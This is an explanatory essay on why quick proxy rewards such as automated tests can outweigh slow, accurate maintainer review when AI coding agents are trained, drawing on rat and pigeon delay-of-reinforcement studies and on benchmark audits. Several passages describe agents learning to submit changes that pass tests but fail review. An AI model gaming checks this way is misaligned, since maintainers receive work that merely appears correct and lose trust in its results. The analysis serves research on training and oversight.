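# Why immediate cheap proxies can overpower delayed accurate oversight in learned behavior

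## Delay, frequency, size and accuracy of a reward

Animals and machine-learning systems both change their behavior in response to its consequences. Often the same behavior produces both a quick, frequent signal that is easy to generate but only roughly tracks what the trainer wants, and a late, infrequent signal that tracks it closely. In many such cases the quick signal has most of the influence on what is learned, even when the slow one would have discouraged the result. Psychologists have studied this in animals since the first half of the twentieth century, mostly with rats and pigeons that work for food. Developers of AI models encounter it when they train on a *proxy reward*, an easily measured signal, such as a passed test or a user's rating, that stands in for what they want. The alternative is *accurate judgment*, a careful assessment of whether the work is good, which is slow and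 usually takes a person's time.

A quick signal usually differs from a slow one in frequency, size and accuracy as well as delay, and much of the effect people attribute to delay comes from those other differences.

### One agent, two signals

Suppose an AI coding agent reads a bug report, edits a software project and submits the change as a pull request. Automated tests run the changed code and check its output within minutes. Two weeks later a maintainer, one of the people who decide what goes into the project, approves or rejects the change. Suppose also, using invented figures, that training updates the agent once an hour and that maintainers have time to review one attempt in fifty.

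| | Automated tests | Maintainer's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | five minutes | two weeks |
| Frequency | every attempt | one attempt in fifty |
| Size | 1 for a pass | 1 for an approval |
| Accuracy | blind to faults that no test exercises | catches many of those faults, with some inconsistency |

Suppose the maintainer now reviews every attempt, so the only disadvantage of the reviews is the two-week delay. The model has already had 336 updates based only on the tests when the first verdict arrives. If the training run lasts ten days, the verdicts arrive too late to affect it, however large or accurate they are as rewards.

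Even without a delay in verdicts, the tests still dominate when reviewers are scarce, because forty-nine of every fifty attempts receive only a test result.

A difference in size can also let the proxy overpower oversight, even when both signals arrive immediately and for every change. If the trainer adds them together, with a pass worth 1 and an approval worth 0.1, an agent that must choose between a change that passes and one the maintainer would like gets ten times as much reward for passing. A single change that does both gets 1.1, so the smaller reward is overpowered only when the two conflict, or when it is too small for the agent to learn from in the time available.

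Accuracy is less clear-cut because both signals are accurate to some degree. The tests' dominance would do no harm if no bad change could pass them, but if some can, an agent trained on tests alone can learn to write such changes. Inconsistent approval by the maintainer also weakens the verdict's influence on the agent. If the maintainer approves 70% of good changes and 30% of bad ones, writing a good change instead of a bad one gains the agent 0.4 of an approval on average, compared with a full approval if the maintainer were always right.

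Any of these causes can produce an agent whose changes pass the tests but fail review. The agent's behavior alone does not reveal which cause is responsible, and the remedies differ. Faster review helps if the problem was delay, but not if the reward for passing the tests is ten times the reward for approval.

### Terms from the animal laboratory

Operant psychology studies how consequences change voluntary behavior. Researchers count *responses*, such as a rat's presses on a lever. For the coding agent, the response is submitting a change. A *reinforcer* is a consequence, such as food, that makes the behavior it follows more likely. A consequence without this effect is not a reinforcer, so a maintainer's approval that never enters training does not reinforce the agent's behavior.

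A *schedule* is the rule that determines which responses produce a reinforcer, and when. A pigeon may get grain for every tenth peck, or for the first peck after a minute has passed. The coding agent works under two schedules, one for tests, which run on every submission, and one for verdicts, which follow about one submission in fifty. The *delay of reinforcement* is the time between a response and the reinforcer it produces. For the coding agent, this is five minutes for a pass and two weeks for an approval.

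### Terms from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trying actions and receiving scores. The program's *policy* is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. For the coding agent, the policy is the language model, and an action is a piece of text or a command that the model produces. An *episode* is one attempt at a task, from reading the bug report to submitting the change. A *reward* is a number that the trainer attaches to an action or to a finished attempt, here 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail.

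The *return* is the sum of the rewards that follow an action within the episode. Many methods shrink later rewards by a factor γ, a little below 1, for every step that passes:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

If γ is 1 and the only reward comes at the end, the return for every action the coding agent took is the test result.

A *policy-gradient update* then changes the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that some actions become more probable and others less. For an action *a* in situation *s*, the change is proportional to

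A × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave the action, and the gradient ∇ log π is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that action more likely. *A* is the *advantage*, which is how much better the action or attempt scored than expected. The update makes the action more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and an advantage further from zero changes the probability more. If the coding agent passes tests that it almost always passes, its advantage is close to zero.

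The calculation needs some estimate of what to expect. *Group normalization*, a common choice for language models, takes it from other attempts at the same prompt. The agent tries the same bug several times, and each attempt *i* with reward rᵢ receives the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Take four attempts, of which only one passes the tests, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25. The passing attempt lies 0.75 above it and each failing attempt 0.25 below. The squared differences are 0.5625 once and 0.0625 three times; they average 0.1875, and the square root of that, the standard deviation, is about 0.433. The passing attempt therefore gets 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each failing attempt gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. (Programs that divide by three in place of four when they average the squares get 1.5 and −0.5.)

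Under this formula, the size of a reward has no effect when the reward is used alone. If the trainer gives 10 for a pass instead of 1, the mean and standard deviation also grow tenfold, so the advantages stay the same. Size matters again if the trainer adds two rewards together before normalizing. If all four attempts pass, or all four fail, every difference from the mean is zero and the group's rewards do not change the model. (Programs add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) So when every attempt passes the tests, the test reward cannot favor the one attempt that a maintainer would have approved.

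### Delay in steps and delay in days

The 1.73 applies to the whole passing attempt, and in the simplest version it reinforces every action equally, including a wrong turn that the agent later corrected. *Temporal credit assignment* is the problem of working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a later reward. It depends on *within-episode delay*, the number of steps between an action and its reward inside one attempt.

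Suppose an attempt takes 200 steps, and at step 12 the agent picks the wrong function to repair. The tests run after step 200 and the maintainer judges the same finished change, so the within-episode delay from that choice is 188 steps for both rewards. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 per step, either reward would count at about 15% of its value at step 12. The two-week wait for the maintainer's verdict doesn't change this figure, because γ applies per step and the agent takes no steps while the change waits in the maintainer's queue.

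*Training delay* is the time, or the number of model updates, between an attempt and the arrival of its reward. In the example, it is five minutes for the tests and two weeks, or 336 updates, for the verdict. Training delay can vary independently of the delay within an attempt. An expert can take a month to judge a chatbot's one-line answer, while the score of a long game can reach the learning program as soon as the game ends.

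Training software can match a delayed verdict to the attempt that earned it. The trainer stores the prompt, every action and the probability the model gave to each action under an identifying number. When a verdict arrives with the same number, the program attaches it to the right attempt, whether two minutes or two weeks have passed. A rat that receives food thirty seconds after pressing a lever has sniffed, turned round and groomed in the meantime, and it may not connect the food with the press. A well-kept log removes this doubt about which attempt earned the reward, but it doesn't show which step within the attempt was responsible, so the maintainer's "no" still can't be traced to step 12.

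Even with a log of the attempt, the model has changed by the time the verdict is used. After 336 updates, the current model might write a quite different change and would seldom produce the code that was judged. Trainers can correct for this by weighting the old attempt by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the model that wrote it, but the ratio becomes erratic as the two models differ more. Until the verdict is applied, the tests also keep shaping the agent with nothing to counter them.

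### How far tests and maintainers disagree

This matters because code that passes the tests often doesn't satisfy the maintainer. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) offers the most direct comparison. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, took changes that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports from public Python projects that grades each change by running tests. Four active maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 of the changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. To check the reviewers' consistency, METR mixed in 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by that figure. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half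 of the changes that passed the tests, and the models scored about 24 percentage points lower when graded by maintainers than when graded by tests.

The maintainers objected to some changes because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, and to others because they broke unrelated code or did not fix the bug despite passing the tests. METR told the reviewers to overlook missing tests, which favored the models, but it gave the models only one attempt, without the chance a human contributor would have to respond to comments. The newest model in the sample, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, so the figure of one half is weak evidence of the size of the gap for current models.

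Better tests would close part of this gap, but no test of behavior could close all of it. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built with maintainers, who spent more than 40 hours on each task writing down what they would require of a change. One task asks for a new function that prints warnings, for use throughout a project. For warnings that run over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and the rest straight to the error output. The result looks identical on the screen to what the maintainer wanted. The change still failed a "blocker" criterion, which marks a fault that would stop a merge, because it assumes that the function will always write to the error output. If somebody later changes where the function writes, the first line of a warning will go to one place and the rest to another.

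The same benchmark reduces the delay that usually comes with accurate feedback. Lu and colleagues turned the maintainers' standards into tests, limits on which files a change may touch, and questions for a language model to answer about the code. All of these run without a maintainer, so the 40 hours of judgment come before the attempt instead of after it. These checks are still a proxy for the maintainer's judgment, but a much closer one than ordinary tests.

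Current models remain well short of those standards. In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) put the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, at 45.5%, with GPT-6 Astra at 42.8% and the open-weight Kimi K3 at 17.7%. A change that fails any blocker scores zero, and one that clears them all earns a weighted total for its other qualities, so these percentages are not shares of mergeable changes. The new version also puts more weight on thoroughness, such as whether an agent that fixes a reported bug also finds the same bug in neighboring code. An agent that fixes only the reported bug can still pass every test written for the report.

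Tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved reliably in 64 runs. Engineers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one, the tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the bug report, so a valid fix that uses any other name fails. Because OpenAI picked problems that a model kept failing, 59.4% is far too high an estimate for the whole benchmark, but the flawed problems found in the audit alone make up about 16% of its 500 problems. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page reporting the research group's own runs of the benchmark, gives an earlier error estimate of 5–10% and now labels the benchmark flawed.

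METR found fewer such errors. When its maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests, they would have accepted one for only 1 of 27 bug reports. The results probably differ because METR's sample included older and weaker models, which fail more often for ordinary reasons. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests, so if OpenAI's findings are closer to the truth, METR's gap of 24 points is somewhat too wide. The finding about changes that passed does not depend on that assumption.

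A newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, has both faults. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken, some because strict tests reject correct work and some because thin tests let incomplete fixes pass. In the group of four attempts above, a thin test could give the push of 1.73 to half a repair, while a strict one could give −0.58 to the fix that the maintainer would have chosen. (Benchmark tests grade finished models; the tests that serve as rewards in training may be better or worse.)

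Maintainers' verdicts are also noisy, as the 68% in METR's check indicates. They are only relatively accurate, and a merge does not always follow a careful assessment. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of coding agents' changes meant to make software run faster, detected no association between including a test and getting merged. For most merged fixes that included tests, the tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they could not have shown that the fix worked.

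### When reviewers run short

How soon, how often and how accurately the maintainer reviews changes all depend on the same few hours of attention. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Proposed changes rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of changes reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a written review comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. Changes that the company labeled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for length.

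So human review became less frequent and, judging by the missing comments, shallower, and it took longer for AI-written changes. The company filled the gap with a faster signal, AI review, which rose from about 19% of changes to 84%. He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that developers later reversed. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but slow damage to maintainability would not show up in that measure. The data come from one company with unusually generous AI budgets, and nobody there was using the reviews to train a model, though a developer who wanted to do so would rely on the same reviewers.

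## How delay weakens learning in animals

An animal has only its memory to connect food with what it did earlier, unlike a training program with a log. The longer the delay between a response and the food it produces, the less the food strengthens that response. Psychologists call this decline the *delay-of-reinforcement gradient*, or delay gradient.

The steepness of the gradient varies widely between experiments. Perin (1943), in *A Quantitative Investigation of the Delay-of-Reinforcement Gradient*, noted this and cited an experiment by John B. Watson in which animals dug through sawdust to reach food. They learned equally well whether Watson let them eat at once or made them wait. Much of the variation seems to depend on what happens during the delay, and some on whether the delay also leaves the animal with less food.

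### Measuring the gradient

The simplest way to test how delay affects learning is to train groups of animals with different delays and compare how fast they learn. Cheung and Cardinal (2005), in *Hippocampal lesions facilitate instrumental learning with delayed reinforcement but induce impulsive choice*, gave hungry rats two levers. Each press on one lever produced a food pellet immediately, after 10 seconds or after 20 seconds, depending on the group. The other lever did nothing. Among rats with undamaged brains, those that got delayed food learned more slowly and settled into pressing the working lever less often. They also pressed the useless lever somewhat more.

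A rat can press again before the food from its first press arrives, so experimenters must decide whether extra presses restart the delay. With a *resetting* delay, they do, and the time between the last press and the food always equals the delay the experimenter chose. But the rat must stop pressing to eat, so a low rate of pressing may only mean that it has learned to wait. With a *nonresetting* delay, extra presses don't change when the food arrives. If the delay is 20 seconds and a rat presses at 0, 7 and 18 seconds, the food from its first press arrives two seconds after its latest one. The *programmed delay* is 20 seconds, but the *obtained delay*, the time from the most recent press to the food, is two. A graph of learning against programmed delay can therefore make delayed food look more effective than it is.

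Johansen, Killeen and Sagvolden (2007), in *Behavioral variability, elimination of responses, and delay-of-reinforcement gradients*, estimated the gradient from what individual rats did before and after a reward. Thirsty rats faced a wall with 20 holes. Poking the nose into one particular hole produced a drop of water if enough time had passed since the last drop. The researchers sorted the pokes by how long before the water they came, from a fraction of a second to about 100 seconds, and counted how often the rat poked the same hole again before the next drop. If water mainly strengthens what the rat has just done, the rat should repeat a poke made one second before the water more often than one made 20 seconds before.

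The rats did so, and an exponential curve fitted the results:

influence = c × e^(−λt) + b

Here *t* is the number of seconds between the poke and the water, and *influence* is the probability that the rat pokes the same hole again in the next interval. The constant *b* is the probability that remains even when the poke came long before the water, *c* is how much immediate water adds to that probability, and λ is how quickly the addition fades with delay. For eight rats of an ordinary laboratory strain, the individual fits averaged c = 0.53, λ = 0.95 per second and b = 0.12. The probability of a repeat was therefore about 0.65 if the water came at once, 0.32 after one second and 0.13, close to b, after four seconds. For eight rats of a hyperactive strain that researchers use as a model of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, λ was 3.89 per second, so almost all the added probability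 disappeared within a second.

These numbers depend heavily on the analysis. When Johansen and colleagues pooled the data from all the rats of a strain before fitting the curve, λ fell to 0.38 for the ordinary rats and 0.63 for the hyperactive ones. At the pooled value for ordinary rats, 22% of the added probability remains after four seconds, compared with 2% under the individual fits. The last poke before the water was also always in the rewarded hole, which the rats visited most often anyway. The gradients became flatter when the researchers left that hole out, so the rats' frequent visits to it probably explain some of the steepness.

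Johansen and colleagues considered their gradients short, since other experimenters had taught rats new responses with delays of up to 30 seconds. They suggested that the many competing responses available in a wall of 20 holes had helped to shorten the gradient. In that box, a drop of water strengthened responses made up to a few seconds earlier, but this is not a fixed limit on a rat's memory.

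### Delays that animals can and cannot bridge

Kennon Lattal's 2010 review, *Delayed reinforcement of operant behavior*, describes both successes and failures with delayed reinforcement. An important difference among the experiments is whether the delay is *signaled*. In a signaled delay, a light, a tone or some other change follows the response and usually lasts until the food comes. In an unsignaled delay, nothing changes until the food comes.

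Rats and pigeons with no training in a response acquired it with unsignaled delays of 10 to 30 seconds, even though unsignaled delays ought to be the hardest to learn with. Lattal also reports an attempt to teach pigeons to peck a key by *hand-shaping*, in which a trainer rewards actions progressively closer to the final response, such as turning toward the key, then moving closer, then touching it. The shaping failed when the reward was delayed by 10 seconds but succeeded when the delay was one second.

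The two results are compatible given what each procedure requires. When a lever is always available and every press produces food, the rat can press it hundreds of times, so a weak connection between press and pellet has time to build up. A trainer who shapes a peck has to strengthen a movement that the bird may make only once or twice before the trainer requires a slightly different one. If the food arrives 10 seconds later, the bird is already doing something else, and the food may strengthen that instead. If this explanation is right, a delay does more harm when a trainer is building a new behavior in small steps than when the animal already makes the right response occasionally.

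The longest delay in Lattal's review is 24 hours. Baboons kept responding for food that came a day later, but the experimenters signaled the delay and introduced it gradually. This shows that food delayed by a day can maintain an already learned response with the help of a signal, but it gives no reason to think that a baboon could learn a new response from food delayed that long without a signal.

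Williams (1991), in *Marking and bridging versus conditioned reinforcement*, measured how much a signal helps animals learn when food is delayed. Four rats had to learn which of two levers was correct when a light was on and which was correct when a noise was playing. Once a rat had made ten correct choices in a row, the rule reversed. Food followed correct choices after 3, 6 or 12 seconds. When a tone filled the delay after correct choices, the rats needed 31% as many trials as they did without a tone. When the tone lasted a second or less at the start of the delay, they needed 41% as many. Earlier work by Williams and Dunn had found no such benefit from a tone never paired with food. The tone therefore probably worked as a conditioned reinforcer, a signal that rewards behavior because food has followed it before.

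The experiment with these rats also shows how easily a study's design can hide a delay gradient. The rats needed more trials on average to learn when the delay was longer, but the difference was not statistically significant. Williams had given every rat the 3-second delay first and the 12-second delay last, and at least one rat improved so much with practice that it learned fastest in the middle of the experiment.

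### Later food or less food

Delaying an animal's food usually also makes the food less frequent. Suppose a pigeon pecks a key the moment it lights up, gets grain immediately and then waits 10 seconds for the next trial. Ignoring the time it spends eating, it can earn six rewards a minute. If the grain comes 20 seconds after the peck and nothing else changes, it can earn only two. Animals often respond less when food is less frequent, so the pigeon might slow down even if the gap between peck and grain had no effect of its own. The maintainer's reviews are also both late and scarce, so if they have little effect on behavior, either could be the reason.

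Weil (1984), in *The effects of delayed reinforcement on free-operant responding*, objected that earlier experiments on delay had confused the two causes in this way. Weil's experiment kept the available rate of food constant. It divided the session into repeating cycles, and food came only at the end of a cycle, if the pigeon had pecked during a set part of it called the window. Weil's dissertation, *The Effects of T(D) Duration and Placement on Operant Behavior* (1980), describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Each cycle lasted 30 seconds, so a pigeon could earn at most one reward every 30 seconds. The window came at the start of the cycle for four of the eight pigeons and at the end for the other four. Weil shortened the window in steps from 30 seconds to a tenth of a second. When it lasted five seconds, food came at least 25 seconds after the peck that earned it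 if the window was at the start, and at most five seconds after if the window was at the end.

The two groups' pecking rates did not differ significantly (p = 0.18). With four birds in each group, the comparison could have revealed only a large difference, but the birds with the early window should have pecked much more slowly if the wait after the successful peck were decisive. The birds had no signal showing which peck had counted and kept pecking after it, so both groups often pecked again shortly before the food came. The 1984 analysis therefore examined the obtained delay, the time between the last peck and the food. This delay was the first significant predictor of pecking rate for six of the eight birds, and the number of rewards obtained was the first for the other two.

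The result is modest evidence that delay has an effect separate from the rate of food. Weil set the position and length of the window but only measured the obtained delay. Fast pecking might therefore have caused the short delays, because a bird that pecks quickly for any reason will usually have pecked shortly before the food arrives. The rate of food did not stay constant either, because the birds missed more windows as these became shorter. But the birds pecked faster as they earned less, so a simple rule that less food means less pecking cannot explain their behavior. Weil's dissertation put more weight on the similarity of the two groups and concluded that the results did not support the usual view of delay.

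Stronger evidence comes from Pavlovian conditioning, in which food follows a cue whatever the animal does. In one experiment in *Delay of Reinforcement Versus Rate of Reinforcement in Pavlovian Conditioning* (2019), cues lasted 40, 70 or 160 seconds, and food came either 10 or 40 seconds after the cue began. Lengthening a cue without moving the food reduces the food per second of cue but doesn't change the delay. The animals responded at similar rates to cues that brought food after 10 seconds, and at a lower rate to cues that brought it after 40. The experimenters controlled the delay directly, but it was the delay between a cue and food, not between the animal's own response and food.

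### Competition for the credit

Delay may weaken learning because the animal's memory of its response fades. Another possible explanation is that the animal associates the reward with other things it experiences closer to the reward in time. If food arrives some time after a rat presses a lever, whatever the rat does in between is closer to the food than the press was. So are the sights and smells of the box, which are present throughout. If the rat associates the food with the box, it has less reason to associate it with the lever, and this effect grows with the delay.

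To find out whether pressing produces food, the rat has to detect a difference between two probabilities:

ΔP = P(food | press) − P(food | no press)

When food immediately follows a lever press, it is obviously more likely when the rat presses than when it doesn't. With a long delay, food often arrives when the rat isn't pressing, so food seems likely without a press too, and being in the box seems to be enough to get it.

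Cheung and Cardinal describe an experiment by Anthony Dickinson and colleagues that supports this account. Rats learned to press a lever for food less well as the delay between press and food increased from 0 to 32 seconds. With a 64-second delay they did not learn at all, judging by control rats that received food at the same times regardless of what they did. But other rats did learn with the 64-second delay after first spending time in the box without a lever or food. The benefit shrank if the experimenters gave free food during these earlier visits. The competition account explains this pattern, since a rat that has spent hours in a box without food has learned that the box does not predict food. A fading memory alone does not explain it, because the memory of a press has the same 64 seconds to fade whether or not the rat has been in the box before.

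Cheung and Cardinal tested the idea by destroying the hippocampus in some rats and giving others a sham operation, which leaves the brain intact, before training both groups on the two levers. The hippocampus helps animals form a memory of their surroundings, so rats without one should be worse at connecting food with the box, and delay should then do less damage to their learning about the lever.

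| Delay | Sham-operated rats | Lesioned rats | Lesioned rats' presses on the working lever, compared with sham |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 | fewer (p = 0.029) |
| 10 seconds | 6 | 9 | no significant difference |
| 20 seconds | 5 | 9 | more, but not significantly (p = 0.141) |

Delay reduced pressing in both groups of rats, but less in the lesioned ones. This lesion-by-delay interaction was statistically significant (p = 0.034 for the working lever). The lesioned rats experienced slightly shorter delays, but the interaction remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

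The lesioned rats' advantage with a 20-second delay was not significant on its own over all of training. It was significant in the sixth session (p = 0.028), which the researchers analyzed separately because it came at the end of the early phase of learning, but they had judged the cutoff for that phase by eye. Part of the interaction also comes from the lesioned rats' poorer performance without a delay. The experiment shows that delay impaired the lesioned rats less than normal rats, but only hints that they learned better than normal rats when food was late. It supports the competition account only indirectly, because the researchers measured presses and did not test what the rats had learned about the box.

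### Learning from a late reward and choosing it

Hippocampal lesions helped rats learn when reward was delayed, but Cheung and Cardinal's second experiment found that they also made rats less willing to wait for a larger reward. A different set of rats, 12 with hippocampal lesions and 7 with sham operations, chose between one pellet immediately and four pellets after a delay that rose during the session from 0 to 60 seconds. A new trial began every 100 seconds whichever lever the rat pressed, so taking the single pellet did not bring the next trial sooner.

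The lesioned rats chose the single pellet significantly more often than before surgery, though at first the difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.08). The researchers then removed the delays for several sessions, and by the last one both groups chose the four pellets more than 94% of the time. When the delays came back, the lesioned rats abandoned the four pellets much more readily than the other rats, and the groups now differed significantly (p = 0.027 in the first three sessions and 0.007 in the next three). So the lesioned rats could tell four pellets from one and preferred four, but were less willing to wait for them.

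Damage to a different region produces both problems. *Nucleus accumbens core lesions retard instrumental learning and performance with delayed reinforcement* (Cardinal and Cheung, 2005) used the same two levers to study rats with damage to the core of the nucleus accumbens, an area deep in the forebrain that responds to expected rewards. These rats pressed slightly more than sham-operated rats when food was immediate, but learned less well when it was delayed by 10 or 20 seconds. Earlier experiments had found that such rats also tend to choose a small immediate reward over a large late one. Cardinal and Cheung ruled out the simplest explanation, that the damage makes large rewards seem smaller, because the lesioned rats were at least as sensitive to differences in reward size as the sham-operated rats. When they damaged the region after training, performance also suffered only if the food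 was delayed.

A late reward can lose to a quick one because the animal never connects it with the response, or because the animal has made the connection and still prefers to eat now. Hippocampal lesions made rats less patient. If weak learning from late rewards were the whole cause of impulsive choice, the lesions should have made the rats more patient or left their patience unchanged. Learning from a late reward and choosing to wait for one are therefore at least partly separate abilities, although the hippocampal evidence comes from two tasks and two sets of animals. Experiments on choice between delays, such as Chung and Herrnstein's with pigeons, mostly measure the preferences of trained animals, so they don't show how well a new animal would learn from either reward alone.

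### Marking the response

If a response gets lost among everything else the animal does, making it stand out should help the animal learn. Lieberman, McIntosh and Thomas proposed this in *Learning when reward is delayed* (1979) and called it *marking*. *Marking in a Visual Operant Discrimination in Pigeons* (Edgar, 1984), a thesis that Lieberman supervised, describes their experiments. After a rat chose one arm of a T-shaped maze, the experimenter immediately picked it up and put it back in the choice box or its home cage. After 60 seconds, the experimenter moved the rat to the start of the maze and fed it if it had chosen correctly. The rats learned very well despite the delay.

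They proposed that being picked up is a striking event, which leads the rat to search its memory for a cause. The most recent candidate is its choice, and the extra attention makes that choice easier to recall when food comes later. In another of their experiments, with a two-minute delay, a two-second light or burst of noise helped even more than handling did. Rats without any marker failed to learn.

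The marker followed both right and wrong choices, so it could not have worked just by rewarding the right ones. Learning was slower when the experimenters waited 30 seconds before giving the marker, which suggests that it did not work just by making the rats more alert in general. In 1983 Thomas, Lieberman and colleagues found that a noise just before the choice worked as well as one just after. This suggested that the noise drew attention to the black or white walls of the maze. They then painted both arms grey and left the black and white only on the doors, so a rat already inside an arm had no distinguishing color to look at. A noise after the choice still helped, which is better explained by the rats searching their memory than by their attending to their surroundings.

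Marking is less dependable than these results suggest. Edgar found no benefit in eight consecutive experiments with pigeons that pecked colored or patterned keys. A clear benefit appeared only when the keys stayed lit throughout the session and nothing signaled the start of a trial. In the failed experiments, a key lighting up may already have drawn so much attention to the choice that a marker could add nothing. In Williams's experiment, the tone that cut the number of trials by about 70% when it followed correct choices had no measurable effect when it followed every choice. The rats took 98% as many trials with a brief tone as with no tone, and 105% as many with a long one. Williams pointed out that the tone, by then a reward in its own right, would also have strengthened the wrong choices. The levers also withdrew after every choice, which may already have marked it well enough.

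Marking differs from a proxy reward because it doesn't indicate whether the response was good. It can only help the animal learn from the later reward, so it cannot teach the wrong behavior as an inaccurate immediate reward can. The tone after correct choices was far more effective, but Williams could sound it immediately only because the correct lever was chosen in advance. When it takes two weeks to find out whether work is good, a signal given within minutes can only mark the work without evaluating it or reflect a guess about its quality.

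## How animals choose between a quick reward and a slow one

A pigeon that has learned what reward each of two keys gives still has to divide its pecks between them. Delaying a reward affects both this choice and the learning that comes before it. Psychologists developed a way to measure choice by varying how often each key gave a reward, then used the same method to study delay.

### The matching law

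In the standard procedure, a pigeon faces two lit keys, each with its own *variable-interval schedule*. Each key has a timer that runs for an unpredictable time, averaging, for example, three minutes. After the timer runs out, the next peck on that key, whenever it comes, produces grain and restarts the timer. Earlier pecks do nothing, so pecking fast earns hardly any extra food. The two schedules are called *concurrent* because they run at the same time.

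Herrnstein (1961), in *Relative and Absolute Strength of Response as a Function of Frequency of Reinforcement*, trained three pigeons this way. The two keys together always offered grain every 1.5 minutes on average, and Herrnstein varied how much of it came from each. In one condition the keys paid every 1.8 and every 9 minutes, so the first supplied 83% of the food. The birds' share of pecks on a key stayed within about eight percentage points of its share of food:

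B₁ / (B₁ + B₂) = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂)

Here B₁ and B₂ are the pecks on each key, and R₁ and R₂ are the rewards the bird gets from them. Psychologists call this the *matching law*.

The result depended on a small penalty for switching keys. No peck could produce food for 1.5 seconds after a switch. Without the penalty, two pigeons that could get about 66% of their food from one key gave it only 50% and 56% of their pecks. Food often became available on one key while the bird was pecking the other, so the first peck after a switch often produced grain. Herrnstein thought this grain reinforced switching itself and made the birds split their pecks more evenly between the keys, an effect that the 1.5-second delay was enough to prevent.

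Matching is a good policy on these schedules, even though the bird doesn't settle on the better key. *Matching Behavior as a Tradeoff Between Reward Maximization and Demands on Neural Computation* (2015) points out that a poor key the bird has ignored for long enough almost certainly has food waiting, so an occasional visit is worthwhile. *The active time model of concurrent choice* (2024) makes the stronger claim that matching gives the highest possible overall rate of food on two concurrent variable-interval schedules. Matching therefore may not be a sign of impatience or shortsightedness.

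### Matching to delay

Shin-Ho Chung and Herrnstein (1967), in *Choice and Delay of Reinforcement*, tested whether pigeons also match their pecks to how soon food comes. Six pigeons pecked at two keys with equal variable-interval schedules. On the standard key, food came 8 seconds after the successful peck for some birds and 16 seconds after it for others. On the comparison key, the delay varied from 1 to 30 seconds. Chung and Herrnstein defined the *immediacy* of a reward as one divided by its delay, and proposed that the share of pecks on a key matches that key's share of the total immediacy.

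If the standard delay is 8 seconds and the comparison delay is 1 second, the comparison key's share should be

(1/1) / (1/1 + 1/8) = 8/9 ≈ 0.89

At the shortest comparison delay, the pigeons made 82% of their pecks on the comparison key. At the longest, 30 seconds, they made 15% of their pecks there, while the rule predicts 21%. The rule was roughly right over this thirtyfold range of delays, though the birds pecked the comparison key less than it predicts at both ends.

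The keys also differed in how often they delivered food. Their timers were set to offer food equally often, but a timer restarts only after the bird has collected the food that is due. Suppose each timer averages 60 seconds, and food then waits one second to be collected on the preferred key but 15 seconds on the other. The preferred key delivers food every 61 seconds and the other every 75, so the preferred key supplies 55% of the food. A bird that prefers a key for its short delay therefore also makes that key the more frequent source of food, and some of the preference that Chung and Herrnstein measured may be a response to frequency.

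Chung and Herrnstein also could not exclude an exponential decline in the comparison key's share, because such a curve comes close to their data. If the share starts at 0.82 at one second and falls by 5.7% with each added second, it is 0.54 at eight seconds, where the keys are identical and it should be 0.50. It reaches 0.15 at 30 seconds.

### Frequency, delay and size together

Pigeons often fall short of perfect matching. *Entropy-based metrics for predicting choice behavior based on local response to reward* (2021) notes that in most studies animals choose the better option less than the law predicts. William Baum's *generalized matching law* allows for this by taking logarithms and adding two adjustable numbers, a sensitivity and a bias. Researchers have extended it to cover delay and amount:

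log(B₁/B₂) = r log(R₁/R₂) + d log(D₂/D₁) + a log(A₁/A₂) + log b

R is again the rate of reward, D is its delay and A is the amount of food in each reward. The delay ratio is inverted because a shorter delay is better. The lowercase letters r, d and a are the animal's *sensitivities* to rate, delay and amount. A sensitivity of 1 gives strict matching, and a lower one means the animal responds less than proportionally. The usual sensitivity to rate of reward in animals is about 0.8, according to *Within-Session Matching Analyses to Quantify the Effects of Individualized Preferred Interactions on Social Time Allocation* (2026).

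The *bias*, b, is a constant preference for one key, unrelated to the rewards it gives. In Chung and Herrnstein's data, a bias of about 0.6 against the comparison key, with a sensitivity to delay of 1, would correct the predictions at both 1 and 30 seconds. Two points are too few to show that this correction is right.

Adding the logarithms of ratios is the same as multiplying the ratios, so separate advantages compound. The following table assumes every sensitivity is 1 and there is no bias.

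| What the quick key offers | Combined ratio | Its share of pecks |
|---|---|---|
| Food three times as often | 3 | 0.75 |
| Food after 2 seconds against 8 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Both | 12 | 0.92 |
| Both, but a quarter as much grain each time | 3 | 0.75 |

Neither advantage is overwhelming on its own, but to offset both, the slow key would have to give 12 times as much grain per reward. If the sensitivities differed, with r and d at 0.8 and a at only 0.5, it would have to give about 53 times as much.

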